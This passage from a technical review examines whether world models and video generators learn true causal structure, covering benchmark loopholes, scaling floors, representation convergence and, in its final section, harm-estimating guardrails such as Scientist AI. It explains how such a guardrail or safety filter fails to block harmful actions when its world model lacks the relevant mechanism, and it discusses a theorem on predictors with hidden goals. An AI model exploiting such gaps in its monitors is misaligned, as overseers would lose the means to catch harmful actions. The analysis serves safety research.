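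An agent can also pass by acting during the test. AutumnBench's planning challenge lets the agent keep interacting with the world, so it can discover what it failed to learn earlier or reach the goal by chance. Warrier and colleagues found that an agent pressing keys and clicking at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 40% of attempts, averaged over all worlds. That makes Claude Opus 4.6's 55.8% less impressive, although the model may have taken far fewer steps.

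The change-detection score has a similar weakness. Its formula gives any late answer at least about 0.2. A random agent triggers the rule change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time. If that agent always answered with the last frame, it would average at least 0.16 without detecting the change, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.198. The masked-frame task is harder to pass by luck, since choosing randomly among the six options would score 17% and Claude scored 44.2%.

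Prior knowledge can help too. A language model that recognises Nim doesn't have to learn its rules by exploring. CausaLab avoids most of this problem by drawing a new graph for every episode, so what the model has read about temperature and conductivity doesn't reveal how they are connected in that episode. A simple control for AutumnBench would be to test the same agent without letting it explore first. That score would reflect prior knowledge, luck or learning during the test, and only the improvement over it when the agent can explore would be evidence of what it learned by exploring.

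## Larger models and more data: does structure improve along with prediction?

Most of the experiments so far tested models of one size, so they don't show whether models converge on the true structure as scale increases. To test this, researchers run a scaling sweep. They train many models over a grid of sizes and amounts of data, then plot the predictive error and structural error of each. Scale brings the learned model to the true structure if both errors approach zero, but not if the structural error levels off while predictions keep improving.

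### The floor

A simple formula often describes how an error falls in such a sweep:

structural error ≈ E₀ + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving the floor, E₀. The floor matters most here because it is the limit to how far the error can fall. The other terms only affect how large the model and dataset must be to get close to that limit. In the two-coin example with passive data, the floor accounts for all of the error.

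Experiments that cover a narrow range of scales give poor estimates of the floor, the error that remains however far scale increases. For example, an error of 0.5x^(−0.2) has no floor, while an error of 0.1 + 0.4x^(−0.28) has a floor of 0.1, where x is the scale relative to the smallest model. Between x = 1 and x = 100, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. At x = 1,000,000, the first error is 0.03 and the second is 0.11.

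When researchers extrapolate a predictive metric to a larger model, they can check the result by training that model. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted a scaling law to video models of driving and extended it to a model eight times as large as any used in the fit. That model's loss came within 3.6% of the value the law predicted. Studies that vary model size or the amount of data and measure structure mostly use simulators, where the true hidden variables are known.

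### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024, published at ICML 2025). They simulated videos of three events: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball with sideways speed falling under gravity. They then trained video generators from scratch with 22, 90 or 310 million parameters, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produced the remaining 29. The researchers located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the true ones.

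In training, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds of 1 to 4. For a ball moving at constant speed, the error on new videos within these ranges fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The true videos themselves have an error of 0.010, because locating a ball in pixels is slightly imprecise.

Tests outside the training ranges used smaller or larger balls, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or both. On these tests, the largest model's error was 0.427. The 90-million-parameter model's errors were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew a hundredfold, with no clear trend. A model with 456 million parameters did no better, and scale didn't reliably help with the other two events.

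The extra videos came from the same ranges, so a law under which balls faster than 4.5 slow down still fits them as well as the law of inertia does. A network's inductive bias determines which law it learns, and making the network fourteen times as large didn't improve that bias.

The failure was only partial, though. A generator that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest familiar one would have an error of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, assuming equal numbers of tests with unusual sizes, unusual speeds and both.

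Kang and colleagues also tried starting from Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet video. After fine-tuning on the constant-speed videos, its errors were 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, both worse than those of the 90-million-parameter model trained from scratch. They suspect that internet videos are too different from videos of plain moving balls to help.

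### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped far more when the test scenes combined familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which objects fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, giving 70 combinations. They trained on up to 60 of these, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept the other ten for testing. Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed physical laws.

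| Parameters | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Testing only on familiar combinations would have missed nearly all of this improvement. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of videos. Both increased together in their experiment, but variety is the more likely explanation because the model trained on six combinations already handled those six well.

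These figures are too imprecise to determine the floor. For the larger model, a power law through the first two points with no floor predicts 10.2% at 60 combinations, while a curve with a floor of 5% predicts 11.6%. The observed 10% comes from only 100 test videos, so both predictions are within one standard error of it, about three percentage points.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues tested how the generators handle unfamiliar cases by training some of them only on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled the training examples. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the generators got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, errors were small for unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and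 large for pairs beyond the edge of the training data.

Another experiment trained generators only on fast balls, with speeds of 2.5 to 4. Some generators were trained only on balls moving right, and others also on mirrored videos. When given a slow ball moving right, the generators trained on mirrored videos sometimes made it turn round. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" behaviour, meaning that a generator imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The explanation therefore needs some other measure of closeness, which the experiment doesn't identify.

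To see which features decide the match, researchers trained generators on red balls and blue squares, then showed them blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape. In similar tests with other pairs of features, colour was the most likely to be preserved, followed by size, velocity and shape.

The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring an object changes nearly all its pixels, while turning a ball into a square changes only those near its edges. When Kang and colleagues replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels, a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. In PokeWorld, too, models tended to drop variables that had little effect on their training loss.

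The conflicts came partly from the training videos, in which every blue object was square and every object kept its shape. When every ball was red, so that colour couldn't conflict with size or speed, the generators kept size and speed correct even at extreme values.

### What larger video models changed

Kang and colleagues write on the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". Evidence from 2026 suggests that this claim is too broad.

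Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six large pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps that swing as an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They used an ordinary video-generation objective with no term for physics. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing, 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect contributed only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training, so ignoring it would have raised the training error very little. Five of the six models reproduced the effect when given two seconds of a swing, but only one, Wan, did so from a single frame, in three of four random seeds. Some of the others, given a single frame, left a lamp released at 60 degrees hanging still in mid-air.

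The lamps' effective lengths, which set their natural periods, ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training. The researchers then tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated which length would produce each generated swing. A model that copied the nearest training example would have produced swings matching those of 0.81- and 1.51-metre lamps. Three of the six models always went beyond the training range in the correct direction, and Wan's median error was at most 6.3%.

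Li and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch on the same videos. Their forecast errors were about half of Wan's, so choosing a model by forecast error would have favoured one of them. Like Wan, they reproduced the longer period of wide swings when given two seconds of motion. But their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan. Given a scene with three hanging objects, they merged the objects into one in the centre, the layout of every training video.

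The comparison doesn't separate the effect of Wan's size from that of its earlier training on varied video. The extrapolation was also short, about 15% beyond the range, while Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above theirs. Still, the result counts against the argument in *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) that a model extrapolates dynamics only when reasoning about dynamics is built into its architecture, because Wan's architecture is general-purpose.

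Video models remain poor simulators overall. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 40 tasks, including reflections, melting ice and magnets. The best scored 57.76 out of 100, and up to 15 of those points reward visual continuity instead of physics.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, gave ten video models prompts that specified gravity, friction and initial speed, then searched for the simulator settings that best matched each generated video. The lowest gravity error was 73.5%, compared with 3.6% when they applied the same method to correct videos. When prompted with the Moon's gravity, one model generated objects that fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's. The test partly measures whether models follow prompts, because the opening image doesn't reveal gravity, and a model that doesn't use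 the number will fail even if it can reproduce how things fall on Earth. Fine-tuning one model on simulated videos with controlled settings reduced its gravity error on new types of interaction from 140% to between 40% and 69%.

### A puzzle cube that large models learn late

In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 8 million videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, whose true state is known exactly. Each model received an image of a solved cube and a list of nine moves, and had to generate the video. The camera shows only three faces, so a model has to keep track of stickers that move out of sight and come back. The table gives the share of moves after which all 12 visible stickers were correct. A PF-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

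| Parameters | Training compute (PF-days) | All visible stickers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | about 0.1 | 44.6% |
| 1 billion | about 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 550 million | 1.33 | 67.1% |
| 1 billion | 3.14 | 83.7% |
| 20 million, also trained to predict sticker colours | 0.0445 | 67.3% |

After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got all the visible stickers right only 3.7% of the time, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Anyone who stopped the sweep at 0.1 PF-days would have concluded from sticker accuracy that large models are hopeless at this task, even though their loss was lower.

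An apparent limit on accuracy can also depend on what the researchers vary. When the 120-million-parameter model's data grew from 5 million to 8 million videos, its accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 49.3%, but larger models scored well above 50%. Guo and colleagues also fitted one power law to the middle third of their best results and another to the final third. The two fits gave widely different estimates of the compute needed for 98% accuracy, and the researchers treat both estimates as illustrations, not training budgets.

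The puzzle itself isn't hard for a network. Networks given lists of sticker colours instead of video were right at least 94% of the time after 20 moves, with only about 2.8 million parameters. The hard part is learning the rules from pixels. As with touch in PokeWorld, a better training target substituted for a large increase in scale. Adding sticker colours as a target let the 20-million-parameter video model match one 27 times its size, using about a thirtieth of the compute.

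### A map of space that improves with data

Liu and colleagues fitted an explicit scaling law to a structural metric while investigating why the orbit network had such a poor map of where its coordinate bins lie. They trained small transformers on sine waves, dividing the range from −1 to 1 into V bins with one token each. They then fitted a linear probe from the bins' learned vectors to their positions, and the part of the variance it left unexplained followed

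1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens. They fitted the formula to between 64 and 1,024 bins, and to between 64 and 1,024 waves of 100 tokens each.

For example, with 1,024 bins and 102,400 tokens:

- D^(−1.15) is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶
- V^(1.33) is about 10,100
- 1 − R² is therefore about 0.52 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,100 ≈ 0.009

The probe would explain about 99% of the variance. Switching to 128 bins would reduce the unexplained variance about 16-fold, and getting the same reduction from more data alone would take 11 times as many tokens. Widening the vectors helped only up to about eight dimensions.

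The formula sets no minimum error, so it predicts that enough data will make the map as accurate as you like. For the orbit network, with 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an unexplained part of about 0.0000001, but the measured value was 0.14, more than a million times as large.

Part of this discrepancy may come from the data, since orbits are more complex than sine waves and don't visit all bins equally often. But Liu and colleagues also ran their sine-wave experiment with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, and the gains slowed markedly at the upper end. The original formula fitted its own 25 combinations almost perfectly (R² = 0.995) but didn't predict this slowdown.

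### When passive records outvote interventions

Adding interventions to passive records could also make the data more varied. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether language models trained from scratch on such data learn the direction of a causal effect, meaning whether raising X raises or lowers Y. In each simulated test world, a hidden cause pushes X and Y in opposite directions, so high X goes with low Y in passive records even though intervening to raise X raises Y.

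Each prompt listed records from one world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In the mixed arm, the records included both passive observations and interventions on X, while in the other arm they were all interventions. Xun trained both arms with the same recipe and questions, then asked about five values of X in each of 50 test worlds and fitted a line to the answers. A clearly rising line counted as correct, a clearly falling one as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

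| Parameters | Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 of 50 |
| 25 million | Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 of 50 |
| 0.93 billion | Mixed | 12 | 18 | 14 of 44 |
| 0.93 billion | Interventions only | 14 | 33 | 3 of 50 |

The larger mixed model gave unusable answers in the other six worlds. Because the records are noisy, even a model that interpreted the interventions perfectly would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. Three reversals in 50 worlds are consistent with that rate, but 14 in 44 are far too many.

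The smaller mixed model had learned to use interventions. When Xun deleted the passive records from its prompts, the average slope of its answers rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true slope. Doubling the number of interventions while leaving the passive records in place didn't help. Xun notes that the passive correlation has the right sign for most pairs of variables in these worlds, so relying on it is usually a good way to predict.

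The interventions-only scores have a serious problem. The causal effect was positive in every training world, so a model could do well by always answering that raising X raises Y. Xun checked this on 50 worlds from another test suite, 27 of which had negative effects. The small interventions-only model got the direction wrong in 24 of these, and the small mixed model in 25. Xun then retrained both models on worlds with positive and negative effects. On worlds like those in training, the interventions-only model's slope was now 0.74 times the true one, while the mixed model's was about zero. The difference between the two arms therefore remained, although the retrained mixed model ignored the interventions instead of reversing the effect.

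The table is less informative about scale. Both sizes trained for 20,000 steps, and at that length a 36-fold increase in size didn't remove the problem. The larger model's answers were mostly flat even with interventions only, where its correct answers fell from 41 to 14. It may have needed more training, like the billion-parameter cube model at 0.1 PF-days.

### How strong is the case for scale?

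Comparisons of existing models tend to favour larger ones. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) tested whether 13 video models assigned lower probability to real videos when they were played backwards, and whether this was more common for videos with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase. All the models did worse than people. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with parameter count (Kendall's tau), which means the larger model did better in about five out of six pairs. Newer models also did better, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from better data and training methods.

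*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it varied only model size, from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept the data and training recipe fixed. A linear probe's error in predicting the position of a ball in a video game fell with each increase in model size. However, larger networks usually have wider layers, which also give the probe more inputs. Larger models may also become more similar to one another, but that is a different kind of evidence.

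Better predictions don't always make a model more useful. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), prediction improved with model size, data and training time. Robot planning improved clearly with training time, but increasing model size helped mainly in one of two designs, and more data made no significant difference.

Defenders of scale can object that small sweeps stop before the important change happens. The cube experiment supports this objection well, but the objection is weaker for the balls outside the training range. When the billion-parameter cube model was getting almost every configuration wrong, it was still failing at its training task, so further training could reward it for tracking the stickers. Kang and colleagues' largest model was already within 0.002 of the best measurable score inside the training range. Learning the law of inertia would hardly have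 reduced its training error, so a late change would have to come from something else, such as a preference for simpler solutions or training on a wider range of motion.

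## Agreement between models: is it evidence of truth?

The true structure behind internet video or text is unknown, so researchers compare models with one another instead of with the truth. They reason that networks with different designs and training data would be unlikely to arrive at the same representation unless something in the world had led them there. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this argument. It claims that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text, and that the representation they are approaching is a statistical model of the reality behind the data.

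### Two measures of resemblance

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because each network has its own coordinates. They compare relations among inputs instead. One measure takes each input, lists the k inputs that each network places closest to it, and counts how many are on both lists:

neighbour overlap = average over inputs of |N_A ∩ N_B| / k

With n inputs, unrelated networks would score about k/n by chance. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10. They gave each image to a vision network and its caption to a language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with vision networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours in ten. They leave open whether that is strong agreement.

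The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry. For each network, it makes a table K of the inner products between every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activation. It then takes the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

If two networks rank the distances between inputs in the same order, but one stretches long distances much more than short ones, every input has the same nearest neighbours in both. The neighbour overlap therefore stays at 1, while CKA falls.

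### World models with different image encoders

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, applied the idea to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a frozen image encoder will produce for the next frame. They trained versions with encoders from four families on five simulated control tasks. Three families (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) are transformers with different training objectives, and the fourth, ResNet, is a convolutional network. They compared the predictors' internal states with those of a reference model, the version with the smallest DINOv2 encoder.

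Over ten passes through the data, neighbour overlap with the reference rose on most tasks for SigLIP and MAE. This rise didn't simply come from the encoders, because overlap was usually lower after one pass than between the raw encoders, and it then recovered without the predictors generally becoming more like their own encoders. With longer training, overlap didn't keep rising steadily.

The ResNet version had the lowest overlap on every task. Yet in a maze task it reached 76% of its goals, about the same as the three versions with larger DINOv2 encoders (72 to 74%), which were among the most similar to the reference. Much of the agreement therefore seems to reflect architecture, and at least in the maze it was a poor predictor of which models were useful.

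Li and colleagues also used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They froze both halves, trained small adapter networks to translate between them, and measured how often a planner using the stitched model reached its goal.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
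| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results suggest that the halves are largely interchangeable. In the Wall task, however, where an agent has to get through a door, combining MAE's early layers with the other models gave a score near zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE being a weaker planner there, but MAE by itself succeeded more than half the time, so weakness alone can't explain the result.

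The adapters may also account for some of the stitched models' success. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights, but none of the eight reported combinations includes one. Li and colleagues' summary score is also lenient, because it divides the stitched model's success rate by the product of the two original models' rates. If the original models each succeed half the time, a stitched model that succeeds a quarter of the time gets a perfect score.

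### How much agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider layers raise the CKA expected by chance. Two sets of random noise with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.5, while their neighbour overlap with k = 10 would be about 0.01. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to compare, which raises the best score expected by chance.

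To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that each picture was paired with a random one, and recomputed the best score over all layer pairs. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. The calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. CKA measures similarity in overall geometry. The correlation for neighbour overlap, which measures whether models place the same inputs close together, stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but finds little evidence that they converge in overall geometry.

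Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the loss can come from calibrating the maximum score over layers. The layer pair with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, even if a different pair has the best real match. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.31 even though the raw score rises.

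Calibration reversed the correlation between CKA and model size in the LLaMA-1 family, from 0.68 to −0.85. It barely changed the correlation in the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues calibrated at a fixed layer (the middle or the last), the correlation kept its sign in all four families they tested.

Their reply leaves open whether models converge globally, but it doesn't restore the original evidence. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their own prediction, so the order of the two steps is not the full explanation. That trend was also based on only three models. When they left out a routine step that clips extreme activations, the trends for another family, BLOOMZ, became strongly negative for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so trends this sensitive to preprocessing are weak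 support for either side.

### The argument, premise by premise

To get from agreement to truth, an argument needs at least three premises:

1. The models really do resemble one another, beyond what chance and the choice of layers would produce.
2. The resemblance extends to the variables and rules that matter for the question at hand.
3. Models that had missed the truth would have been much less likely to agree.

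The calibration dispute is only about whether models really resemble each other. Their neighbour overlap is clearly above chance, so this premise is reasonably secure. It is less certain that the resemblance grows with scale.

It is more doubtful that the resemblance extends to the details that matter. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with many more candidate neighbours. Among 1,024 candidates, the ten nearest may only have to share a broad category. Among 15 million, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while overlap between networks trained on the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the candidates, overlap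 was stable, which suggests that images and text share mostly coarse structure. Shi and colleagues point out that the larger set tests a finer scale, so the fall doesn't contradict the original result. But the finer scale may be what matters for a world model, since two models can both group heavy trucks with light trucks and still predict different stopping times for each.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also agree on the network of shortest links that connects all the inputs, but agree less when the lengths of the links must match too. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join nearest neighbours, so counting shared links mostly repeats the measure of neighbour overlap.

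Inferring truth from agreement depends mostly on the premise that wrong models would have disagreed. Suppose each of two models independently has an even chance of finding the right variable, and otherwise picks one of ten wrong ones at random. They agree on the right variable 25% of the time and on a wrong one 2.5% of the time, so agreement raises the probability that they are right from 50% to 91%. If instead they share whatever makes them right or wrong, they always agree, and the probability stays at 50% no matter how many models of the same kind are added.

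Models share a lot in practice. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On familiar materials, better models resembled the best one more closely, which fits the hypothesis. But models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same incomplete information. (Agreement on close neighbours was lower there than on familiar materials.)

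Agreement also depends on the training objective. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), two networks trained to fill in hidden parts of chest X-rays had an agreement score of 0.411, compared with 0.062 for two trained to predict labels. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, can also create agreement. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met the study's standard for agreement on neighbours or CKA at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, pairs met it reliably from 4,096 examples.

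Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to agree on the truth: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks are biased toward simple solutions. The first reason is the strongest, because each new task can rule out some wrong representations. But a shared bias toward simplicity leads networks to the truth only if the truth is simple in the networks' own terms, as in the theorem about low-degree tasks. Otherwise, it leads them all to the same error.

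They also prove a convergence result for an idealised world. The learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If pictures and words each correspond one-to-one to the same events, these probabilities are identical for both, so the two learners converge on the same geometry.

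The one-to-one assumption fails whenever something is hidden, like the disc's mass in PokeWorld, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly cover such cases. Even when the assumption holds, co-occurrence has no direction in time. A light that cycles through red, green and blue gives the same co-occurrences as one that cycles through blue, green and red, so learners in both worlds would converge on identical geometry, although the correct forecasts are opposite. Models that agree perfectly in this proof agree only on which events occur together, but a world model must also represent the order of events.

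### A hundred networks, one wrong variable

Suppose a robot gives wooden blocks a brief push, always with the same impulse, and records how far they slide. A block's speed after the push is inversely proportional to its mass, and the distance it slides is proportional to the square of that speed, so a block with twice the mass slides a quarter as far. Every block in the training data is solid oak, so its mass is a fixed multiple of its volume, which is easy to see.

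A hundred networks of different sizes and designs learn to predict the distance, and all store volume. Any two have a neighbour overlap of 1 and the same geometry except for scale, so stitching them together only requires multiplying by a constant. A probe for mass also succeeds, because an oak block's volume determines its mass exactly.

Now the robot pushes a hollow block that looks the same as a solid one but has a quarter of its mass. If a push slides the solid block 10 centimetres, all hundred networks predict that the same push will slide the hollow one 10 centimetres, but it slides 160. Because the networks still agree on hollow blocks, measuring their agreement on unfamiliar cases would not expose the error. Training on more oak blocks would not help, but training on a few hollow ones would, provided the networks could tell them from solid ones, for example from the resistance measured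 during an earlier push.

Low agreement between models doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. The orbit networks that represented an ellipse and those that represented a force had different geometries, but both descriptions can carry the same information. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), pairs of systems encoded the same known variables but scored low because each compressed them into fewer dimensions differently.

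### Measuring agreement and recovery together

When the truth is known, researchers can test whether agreement between models predicts recovery of the true structure. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) answers this question exactly for a simple case. The data have d dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction except one, which has a variance of 1 + β and represents the main hidden factor. Two models each estimate the variances and correlations from their own n samples, then generate outputs from the same random input.

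The similarity of the two outputs rises smoothly towards 1 as n/d grows. The hidden direction, however, stays completely undetected until n/d exceeds 1/β². With β = 0.2, that takes 25 samples per dimension. At 20 samples per dimension, the outputs already have a similarity of about 0.99, but neither model's leading direction has any relation to the true one. (With a strong factor the order reverses, and models can find it before their outputs match.)

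Agreement about the leading direction is a much better guide to the truth. In this model, the overlap between the two estimated directions equals the square of each one's overlap with the true direction. This holds because the two models have separate samples and an estimator that finds the right answer with enough data, so their errors are independent. The oak-block networks have neither separate samples nor such an estimator. Maillard and Goldt found a similar difference between the two kinds of agreement in image generators trained on photographs of faces, but the true factors behind those images are unknown, so the result can't show which kind tracks the truth.

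A test of agreement between world models would have to include shared errors deliberately. Researchers could train several hundred models in a simulator, in groups that differ in size, data, objective and architecture. Some groups would share all their training data and others none. In some simulated worlds, a visible decoy would correlate with the hidden variable, as volume does with mass, at 0.9, 0.99 or exactly 1.

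For each group, they would measure agreement at fixed layers and at several neighbourhood sizes, along with stitching and its random-weight control. They would measure recovery separately, using probes and how forecasts respond to interventions that break the link with the decoy. The main test would be whether, among groups with equal forecast error, those whose models agree more also recover more of the true structure.

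An experiment could test whether models that agree recover the true state better than models that forecast equally well but disagree. If they don't, agreement adds nothing to an ordinary forecasting score. If they do only when their training data and objectives differ, then agreement among models trained on much the same internet data is weak evidence, however many models agree. Li and colleagues' tasks already run in simulators that record the true state, so a first version of the experiment would need little more than probes and a few interventions on models like theirs.

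## Results that would decide the question for safety-relevant world models

A wrong latent structure could do much more harm in a model that people use to judge whether an action is safe than in a network that plays Othello. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same problem in safety filters, which use a world model to block unsafe actions and can become overconfident in dangerous situations when the model is wrong. It proposes estimating the model's errors from live observations and correcting the filter. This works only if the model makes some harmless mistakes before it makes a serious one.

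### A guardrail that depends on its theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

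*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how such an estimate depends on the theory. In its simplest example, the probability of harm from taking action a in state s, under theory τ, is

P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) P(harm | s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under one and a 20% chance under the other. A Bayesian learner that starts with even odds keeps both theories and reports the average, about 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. A single network trained in the ordinary way might represent only the first theory, report 0.1% and let the action through. Misspecification can mislead even the Bayesian learner, as in the coin example where the odds reached 150 billion to one in favour of the wrong direction.

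Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer and more accurate, because its training objective has a single best solution. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) identifies that solution as the posterior given a fixed dataset. More computing power can bring the network closer to this posterior, but the posterior may still differ from the truth, depending on the data and the available hypotheses.

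The 2026 paper assumes that at least one correct causal model is among the hypotheses, which is plausible for an ideal learner that considers every possible computer program but less so for a finite network. It also assumes that the data eventually reveal as much about the causal structure as all observable facts could. This can hold even if the structure stays ambiguous. For example, if nobody ever sets either of the two coins, everything observable is compatible with both causal directions. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior would recognise the relevant hazards.

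Their guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, so a limit of 1 would block it. If the world model lacks the mechanism that causes the harm, both probabilities are estimated at 0.1%, and the guardrail would not block the answer even with a lower limit.

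The paper's main theorem, which concerns hidden goals, bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

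This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a gap in the world model would make the mistakes far from independent. If the guardrail has no variable for the kind of harm involved, that one omission could produce all 10,000 mistakes without any hidden goal. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, so it doesn't count hazards that the posterior misses.

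In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he believed the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If such an agent also planned with the world model, errors in the model would affect both its plans and the checks on them.

### Facts and reports

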